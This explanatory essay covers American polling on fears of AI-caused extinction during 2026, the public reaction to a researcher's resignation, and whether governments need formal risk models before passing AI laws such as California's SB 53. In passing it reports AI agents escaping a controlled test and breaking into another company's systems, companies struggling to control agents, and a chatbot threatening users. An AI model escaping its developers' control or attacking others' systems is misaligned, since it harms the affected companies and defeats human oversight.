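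By the spring of 2026 opinion was gloomy but fairly stable. YouGov (2026) found that 46 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society, almost the same as the previous June, and that 75 per cent wanted more regulation. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that people were using AI more but viewing it less favourably. According to Gallup (2026), the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 per cent in a year, and from 30 to 20 per cent among adults under 30.

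### Six days in September

People had more reasons to distrust AI after the summer. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a controlled test and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The newsletter Understanding AI describes steady news over those months of companies struggling to control their agents. Many Americans were already angry about data centres, and some were campaigning against AI surveillance cameras.

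On 8 September OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The same day Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The *Wall Street Journal* published his story that day, and CNN interviewed him. Within about a week his post had over 170 million views. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so far fewer people will have read it.

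Hubinger publicly backed Coxon on Wednesday and gave his own estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, joined OpenAI's board the same day. He wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better methods, and that "most people could die", Axios reported.

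Public interest rose quickly. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times, daily readership of Wikipedia's page on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, to a record. Soares's publisher told him he had sold more books on Wednesday than he usually did in a week. On Thursday, two parents at a school hockey match in New Jersey asked their congressman, Josh Gottheimer, what was going on. But that evening an executive coach spoke to about a dozen chief executives at an event near San Francisco, and none of them took the threat to humanity seriously.

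SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports what President Trump and AI company leaders said next. On Friday a reporter asked Trump whether he had concerns about extinction. He replied, "No, I don't have any," and said his worry was losing the race to develop AI. On Saturday Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay in which he argued for deliberately slowing the growth of AI's abilities. Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's first commitment. Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also publicly agreed with Amodei. On Sunday Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things he said would not happen, and soon began calling the danger a hoax.

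### What the pollsters found

The first large poll began that Sunday. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that Public First, polling for *Politico*, asked people how much risk there was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Seventeen per cent called it "almost certain", 20 per cent significant and 26 per cent moderate, making up the 63 per cent in the headlines. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) followed on 18 September, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September.

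Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports a poll that Yahoo News and YouGov ran in October 2025. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports one that the magazine The Argument ran in early summer 2026. The latest figure, from October 2026, appears in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

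| Poll | Dates | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity |
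| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | October 2026 | Adults nationwide | 33% saw a high risk of human extinction |

These polls asked questions too different to show a trend. Joined into one series, their results would suggest that fear of extinction halved by June, more than doubled in September and halved again in October. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could honestly tell *Politico* that the risk is moderate, Quinnipiac that they are somewhat concerned, The Argument that extinction is unlikely and ABC that the risk isn't high.

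People also give answers that are hard to reconcile. In the Yahoo poll, 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least 14 per cent must have said this and also said that AI would probably destroy humanity. An AI might destroy humanity without being more intelligent than people, but it seems more likely that many of these respondents had not thought much about the subject.

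Answers to repeated questions are a better guide to the effect of that week, and they changed surprisingly little. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults over the four days to 20 September, 39 per cent said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If the August poll was about as large, chance would produce a gap that size more than one time in ten. Yet 69 per cent had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

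Neither of those questions mentions extinction, so opinion about extinction may have moved more. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers to its extinction question in 2023 and 2026. Concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals but went from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives. Two results three years apart can't show how much of the rise among liberals happened in September. So there is much stronger evidence that millions of people began talking about extinction that week than that millions began to believe in it.

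These polls also do not establish whether concern lasted. ABC's poll came a few weeks later but used a different question. Extinction ranked last among the risks in that poll. Seventy-three per cent of people saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs and 62 per cent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions.

### Why Coxon and not the others

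Several people had resigned before Coxon. William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to make responsible decisions. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic and wrote that "the world is in peril". Neither resignation caused nearly as much alarm as Coxon's. In March the Oscar-winning director Daniel Roher released a documentary about AI risk, *The AI Doc*, and later admitted he had expected it to have more impact. In September his friends and family started calling him about the risks.

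Someone who gives up a good job to issue a warning is easier to believe than someone who is paid to issue one. Coxon left Anthropic when, according to Axios, it was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. But Saunders and Sharma also gave up good jobs, so personal sacrifice can't explain why people listened to Coxon and not to them.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing, has a better explanation. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) argues that earlier warnings had little effect because the public wasn't yet receptive to them. The Hugging Face hack and results like Navier–Stokes changed that, so Coxon's resignation caused widespread fear.

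The hack fits this account better than the Navier–Stokes solution does, because it had already been in the news for weeks when Coxon resigned. OpenAI published the solution on the day he resigned, too late to change the public mood beforehand, though it may have made his warning seem more plausible once people had heard both. A software executive told the *Wall Street Journal* that his customers used to assume nobody would target them, and that the hack and the Anthropic posts had changed their minds.

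Even the hack had little effect on the wider public until someone explained why it mattered. Most people in Engagious's August focus groups had never heard of it. A likely explanation is that Coxon's warning got people to pay attention to the hack, which in turn made him sound less like science fiction. Something similar happened in 1988, when Hansen told Americans what the drought they were seeing might mean.

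Publicity also helped. Coxon had arranged the *Wall Street Journal* story before he posted, and Lambert suspects he asked campaign groups to spread the word. Kokotajlo's interview with Joe Rogan, one of the world's most popular podcasters, came out the same day. Allies of Trump and the technology industry have suggested that AI safety charities planned all of this. Coxon says he consulted people who had left AI companies for similar reasons but made the decision himself. Lambert doesn't think it was a conspiracy, mainly because nobody involved seems to have expected the post to spread so far. Campaigners had also tried hard to publicise earlier warnings, with much less success.

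Agreement among the industry's leaders can't have started the alarm, since Amodei's essay came out four days after the resignation, but it may have kept the alarm going and made Coxon harder to dismiss as a crank. About half of the people in *Politico*'s poll thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. That is fairly generous, given that 74 per cent of people in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may reason that a chief executive has no obvious motive to tell customers that his product could kill them.

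Politicians' cues probably matter more for what happens next. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that soon after Trump's denials, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Conservatives had been slightly more worried than liberals about extinction in 2023, so a division like the one over climate change could be starting. Trump isn't the only possible cause, because warnings from AI company leaders had failed to persuade conservatives in Engagious's July focus groups, before his denials.

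The parties are still less divided on AI than on climate. In *Politico*'s poll, 60 per cent of Trump's 2024 voters and 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, joined the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders at a meeting in Washington on 15 September to demand a stronger response, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Republican voters were therefore hearing conflicting cues from their own side.

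Timothy Gowers, a British winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, has described how he changed his mind. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky and was not convinced, mainly because he doubted that AI could want anything. Gowers (2026) recalls in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Jacob Tsimerman won the same medal in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was turning to AI safety. Tsimerman asked Gowers to advise his new institute, and Gowers decided he should think harder about the danger. He then learned the details of the Hugging Face hack and read Soares and Yudkowsky's book within a day.

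Gowers remains very uncertain how likely extinction is, but he now wants many more people to take the question seriously. As a mathematician, he would be more likely than most people to insist on a mathematical model first, but he credits his change of mind to a colleague he respects, an incident and a book of arguments. He also admits that he had avoided the subject because he feared the moral responsibilities it might bring. Other people may have avoided it for the same reason, and a better model would not remove that fear.

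### The 10 per cent

Others had given estimates similar to Hubinger's before. Hinton had put the chance of extinction at between 10 and 20 per cent, Musk had gone as high as 20, and in 2025 Amodei had given a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly". The speaker and the timing were new. Hubinger leads the team at Anthropic that is supposed to prevent such a disaster, he spoke the day after a colleague had resigned over the risk, and he admitted that the company had no plan. Axios compared this to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

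Hubinger introduced the estimate with "I personally think" and offered no calculation. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), the journalist Amanda Shendruk calls it "a hunch with a percent sign". She points out that because a percentage sounds scientific, readers may assume it is based on a measurement. If she is right, the number was persuasive partly because readers assumed it came from a model, when none existed. Similarly, *AI 2027*'s model may have given it credibility with readers who never opened the model. But Coxon's post had spread widely before Hubinger gave any number.

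Shendruk's article also shows how easily such an estimate changes as people repeat it. She quotes Hubinger correctly as saying "within the next decade", then describes his estimate as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. The Irish Times put the same date in a headline. The writers probably confused Hubinger's ten years with Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade".

The mistake is large. If the danger were the same every year, a 10 per cent chance over ten years would mean only about a 4 per cent chance by the end of 2030. Hubinger may think the danger is concentrated in the next few years or will grow towards the end of the decade, but nobody can tell which from a single figure. If he had published a model with a probability for each year, a reporter could have looked up 2030.

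### What people did about it

Before September, few voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction treated it as a top issue. In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 per cent of all voters put AI among their two most important issues, and 25 per cent thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high. About 2 per cent therefore did both, which is roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. The belief made almost no difference to whether people ranked AI as a top issue.

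This could change quickly. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, compares AI with abortion. Until the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, polls gave little sign of how much ending it would hurt Republicans. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears it would take a crisis to make AI a priority in the same way.

SmarterArticles argues that the warnings in September changed people's beliefs but not their behaviour. Some of its evidence is weak. It points out that AI was not among the 16 national problems in Gallup's March 2026 survey of Americans' worries, but respondents couldn't choose a problem that Gallup hadn't listed. It also cites a London march of about 300 people, which its organisers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The march was far smaller than the nuclear freeze rally of 1982, but it took place in February, so it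 can't show how people reacted to the September warnings.

Some people did react. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a small AI safety charity, received several private donations in the two days after Hubinger's post, including one of $40,000. In Britain, almost one adult in four told the pollster Opinium that the warnings had made them use AI less or stop using it, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, though most of them had only cut down. Usage records from the AI companies would be better evidence, because people are poor judges of why they changed a habit and are more likely to say yes when the question mentions the warnings.

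Most people who use AI have apparently kept using it despite public concern. About half of American adults were using chatbots early in 2026 and roughly a quarter used them every day, although majorities thought AI was advancing too fast, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). People can use AI and worry about it without being hypocritical. In ABC's poll, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society, but 50 per cent said it was good for them personally. Someone who gives up a chatbot loses a useful tool and does almost nothing to prevent extinction, just as one driver who gives up petrol does almost nothing to limit global warming. Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to reduce people's concern. In late 2024, 49 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36 per cent of all adults.

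Support for a policy is a fairer test, because a law would bind everyone. In *Politico*'s poll, 48 per cent of Americans wanted to pause AI development and 31 per cent wanted to continue it. In Quinnipiac's poll, which offered more choices, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. But supporting a policy in a poll takes little effort, and politicians have more reason to care about an issue that might decide votes. Shortly before the midterm elections of 3 November, Reuters described noise from data centres as the AI issue putting pressure on politicians.

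## What governments have required before acting on AI

People can tell a pollster that they want to pause AI development without working out the details, but an official drafting a law has to decide which danger to tackle first, where the rule starts to apply and how to justify the cost to whoever pays it. This suggests that officials need a formal predictive model before they can do much about a danger, even though the public can fear it without one.

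### The case for giving officials numbers

SaferAI, a French non-profit that tries to measure AI's risks, holds a version of this view. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues argue that developers should describe each way an AI system could lead to harm, then estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. Officials could use the estimates to rank dangers, weigh them against AI's benefits and choose safeguards. A regulator could also compare the estimates with a limit society had set in advance.

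Murray, Barrett and colleagues explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) that American aviation regulators limit failures that would stop an aircraft from flying and landing safely to fewer than one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of non-stop flight.

AI companies have nothing comparable. Most set capability thresholds, adding safeguards once tests show a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a known biological weapon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these thresholds use a model's abilities as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm. Someone who knows only that a model has crossed a threshold can't tell how many deaths to expect or how many the safeguards would prevent. The companies' safety plans still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds in July 2026, according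 to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian Treasury, defended the use of cost–benefit analysis for extinction risk in a lecture that May, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He accepted that nobody can calculate the probability of extinction as an insurer would, but he thought that without such analysis governments would have no disciplined way to weigh the loss. He cited later work by Charles Jones, which suggests that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the danger from AI could be worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

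The reasoning starts from what people pay for their own safety. If they would give up $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, then a programme that cut everyone's risk by that much would be worth $10,000 per person, more than a tenth of American GDP per capita. But an official would first have to know how large the risk is and how far the money would reduce it. Leigh quoted the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk of extinction from all causes over the coming century. That estimate is largely a matter of judgement, so a minister who does this calculation still has to rely on someone else's judgement for the most important number.

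### What SaferAI's models estimate

SaferAI has built formal models of its own, but they are about cybercrime. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues describe nine kinds of attack and estimate the damage each does in a year:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 gangs each attack 50 small firms a year, 2 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The damage is $50 million a year. If AI lets each gang attack 60 firms a year and raises the success rate to 3 per cent, the damage rises to $90 million. The real models also split the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and then spreading through it.

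To estimate what AI changes, the team asked nine cybersecurity experts about one of the nine kinds of attack. The experts judged, for example, how likely an attacker was to complete a step with help from an AI that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. They gave a best guess and a range, discussed their differences and answered again. This took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so the team used language models instead of experts for the other eight kinds of attack. It then combined the ranges into a spread of possible damage, using the same repeated sampling as the MTAIR diagram. In seven of the nine cases, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage.

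Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet. SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, says that the team has not checked the models against records of real attacks, and that the models treat the factors as independent and assume that defences never improve. One reader objected that criminals would attack far more often if AI made attacks more profitable, and that victims would spend more on defence as their losses grew. He thought experts would allow for these reactions if SaferAI asked them directly for the total damage. The team answered that people reason better about narrow questions, and that a total does not show which step to defend. Finding out which step to defend is a good reason to build a model, even if its total is no more accurate than an expert's guess.

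However, none of the nine models covers extinction. SaferAI is extending the method to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but for loss of control over AI it is trying a "very different", more qualitative approach. So some of the strongest advocates of numbers have them only for harm that people can already count in dollars. If officials needed a model before acting, they could not yet act on the risk of extinction.

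Touzet and colleagues also found that officials in other fields make some decisions without probabilities. An airliner must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. The US Navy's programme for certifying that submarines will stay watertight accepts only facts verifiable by observation, measurement or testing, so it excludes probability estimates.

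Narayanan and Kapoor distrust estimates of extinction risk for a similar reason, but the Navy draws the opposite conclusion about who should bear the uncertainty. The Navy denies a certificate to a builder who lacks evidence that a submarine is safe. Such a rule would probably amount to a ban on the most advanced AI, as would any demand for proof of safety, because nobody can list every way a general-purpose system might fail.

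### Newsom's veto and the quarrel over evidence

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against mass deaths and other catastrophes, and to keep the ability to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, although a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

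Newsom did not ask for a probability of extinction, and it is hard to tell what evidence would have satisfied him. In a statement published by the California State Senate, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

When Newsom vetoed a California AI bill in 2024, he asked a group of researchers for an analysis (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) the following June. The report counts simulations, historical comparisons and attempts to make AI systems misbehave as evidence, alongside harms that have already happened. The science of testing AI is too immature for a rule as strict as medicine's requirement for randomised trials. Bommasani and colleagues noted that experts disagree about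 the probability of severe harm, and advised the state to prepare anyway. They mainly suggested disclosure, outside testing, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting accidents.

Other researchers thought the demand for evidence was a danger. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that high standards of proof favour delay because the available evidence is skewed. Companies decide which failures to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory. Most computer science professors at leading universities have taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. Tobacco and oil companies used calls for more research to put off regulation for decades.

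Tobacco is an imperfect comparison for AI. Casper and colleagues quote a doctor who urged Congress in 1965 to wait for better evidence, but by then researchers had strong statistical evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause extinction, so asking for proof can be reasonable for AI even if it was a delaying tactic for tobacco.

Casper and colleagues' better argument depends on what kind of rule a government is considering. A substantive rule limits what a company may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. A process rule governs how the company goes about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because companies then have to produce the missing information. They list 15 possible measures, from registering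 large models to reporting accidents. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety.

This brings them closer to their opponents than their tone suggests. In the article they criticise most, Bommasani and 16 others (2024) asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal policy". Many of those 17 have since argued that governments should not sit idle, and that rules on testing and disclosure can speed up the research. Neither side asks for a forecast of extinction before a government can require a report. They mainly disagree about how much evidence a costly rule needs and how long it is safe to wait for that evidence.

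Governments that act early on AI may impose useless or unnecessary rules, but waiting may leave people unprotected. The International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this the "evidence dilemma" in January 2025.

Some invented figures show how the two risks trade off. Suppose that a ban on AI would do 1 unit of harm and the disaster it prevents would do 100. Officials think the chance of disaster over the next ten years is equally likely to be 5 per cent or practically zero. Banning now would prevent an average expected loss of 2.5, for an expected net gain of 1.5. If officials could first learn which figure was right, they would ban AI only in the dangerous case, and their expected net gain would be 2. The information is therefore worth 0.5. But if the danger is spread evenly over the ten years, each year of waiting adds an average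 expected loss of 0.25, so a two-year delay would cancel the value of the information.

Waiting also makes sense only if the evidence will arrive and people will notice it. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* argued that there was "plenty of time" to work on controlling superintelligence. One reason it gave was the lack of any evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the research at the leading companies. A government that had relied on the paper's reassurance would have had to revise its plans in little more than a year, though this does not show that extinction is likely.

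### What the laws ask for

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. The largest developers must publish their plans for assessing and reducing such risks, and developers must report serious incidents to the state.

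An incident that killed everyone would meet this definition, but the law does not treat extinction separately or estimate its probability. Its opening findings refer to the working group's principles and to "concern" that advanced AI could enable biological attacks or escape human control. The companies choose their own thresholds.

SB 53 also selects models by computing power, the feature Newsom had criticised in SB 1047. New evidence doesn't seem to have changed his mind about that. The more obvious difference is that SB 53 requires much less of companies. It neither requires them to be able to shut a model down nor bans them from releasing one that poses an unreasonable risk.

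New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The legislature's original version, from June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass harm. The version that takes effect in January 2027 drops that ban and requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. An Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and will also require yearly independent audits from 2028. A company's duties under these laws depend on its size and the kind of AI it builds, not on an estimate of the chance of extinction.

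Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed an AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Energy Department test advanced systems and collect data on dangers such as loss of control. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists the bill, along with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice, among the texts that mention loss of control. Under the bill, the government would begin testing to gather evidence of these dangers, without needing that evidence first.

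The European code comes closest to what SaferAI wants. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to model four dangers and estimate how probable and severe each one is: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. But they can give their estimates in words, such as "unlikely" or "moderate", so a company can comply without a formal predictive model. The EU also passed the AI Act before any company had done this modelling.

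The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the hardest case to explain with any theory that governments act because they accept a risk. President Trump signed it with AI companies on 29 September 2026, about two weeks after dismissing the danger of extinction. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The commitments are voluntary, and some company leaders were already asking for restraint, so the president gave up little. Public alarm may have mattered, but he can hardly have signed because of a forecast of extinction.

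Only one of these proposals directly addresses the possibility that humanity could lose control for good. On 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had safety rules in place. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also called for international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders pointed to the Hugging Face hack. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* shows that he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez relied on warnings from scientists and company leaders when they proposed to halt data centre construction. The sponsors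 used the hack and these warnings to make a case that Cowen would have based on a model.

A regulator would need good tests of AI ability to enforce the ban, but not an estimate of the probability of extinction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A company could argue for years about whether its system had reached that level, and others could argue that some systems already have.

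| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What it asks for | Part played by a probability or model of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Published safety plans, incident reports | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Published safety plans, incident reports | None in its main duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | None in the audit duty |
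| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | Risk modelling, including loss of control | None beforehand; companies estimate risks afterwards |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Safety teams, outside auditors | None in the reported commitments |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Announced, not passed | A ban on superintelligence and a pause | None in the announcement |

### Whether costlier measures need a model

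The political claim is false as stated, because governments have acted on AI without a model of extinction. Many of their rules address smaller disasters, but California and the EU both included loss of control, the route to extinction that worries researchers most. Both acted before researchers had finished analysing this risk, which *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) calls one of the hardest AI risks to analyse concretely.

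Governments seem to need little evidence to require disclosure, but much more to forbid anything. California and New York dropped the strictest parts of their bills and kept the disclosure rules. Congress has not passed the Sanders–Casar ban. Even at the height of the alarm in September, Understanding AI wrote that any AI legislation was unlikely to pass before the new year, partly because the House had just begun a seven-week recess.

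The lack of a formal predictive model may not explain this pattern. Bans cost companies more than reporting requirements do, so companies fight them harder, and many politicians fear falling behind China. The Commerce Department's brief suspension of Fable 5 was also costly, but officials ordered it based only on a test of the AI model's hacking skill, without a forecast of extinction. Governments have also removed rules without new evidence of safety. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

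No government has yet had to respond to a credible model showing a high risk of extinction from AI, so the narrower claim is untested. But as with the Senate's 1997 vote on climate treaties, politicians who worry about the cost or about China could accept a model of AI risk and still vote against a pause.
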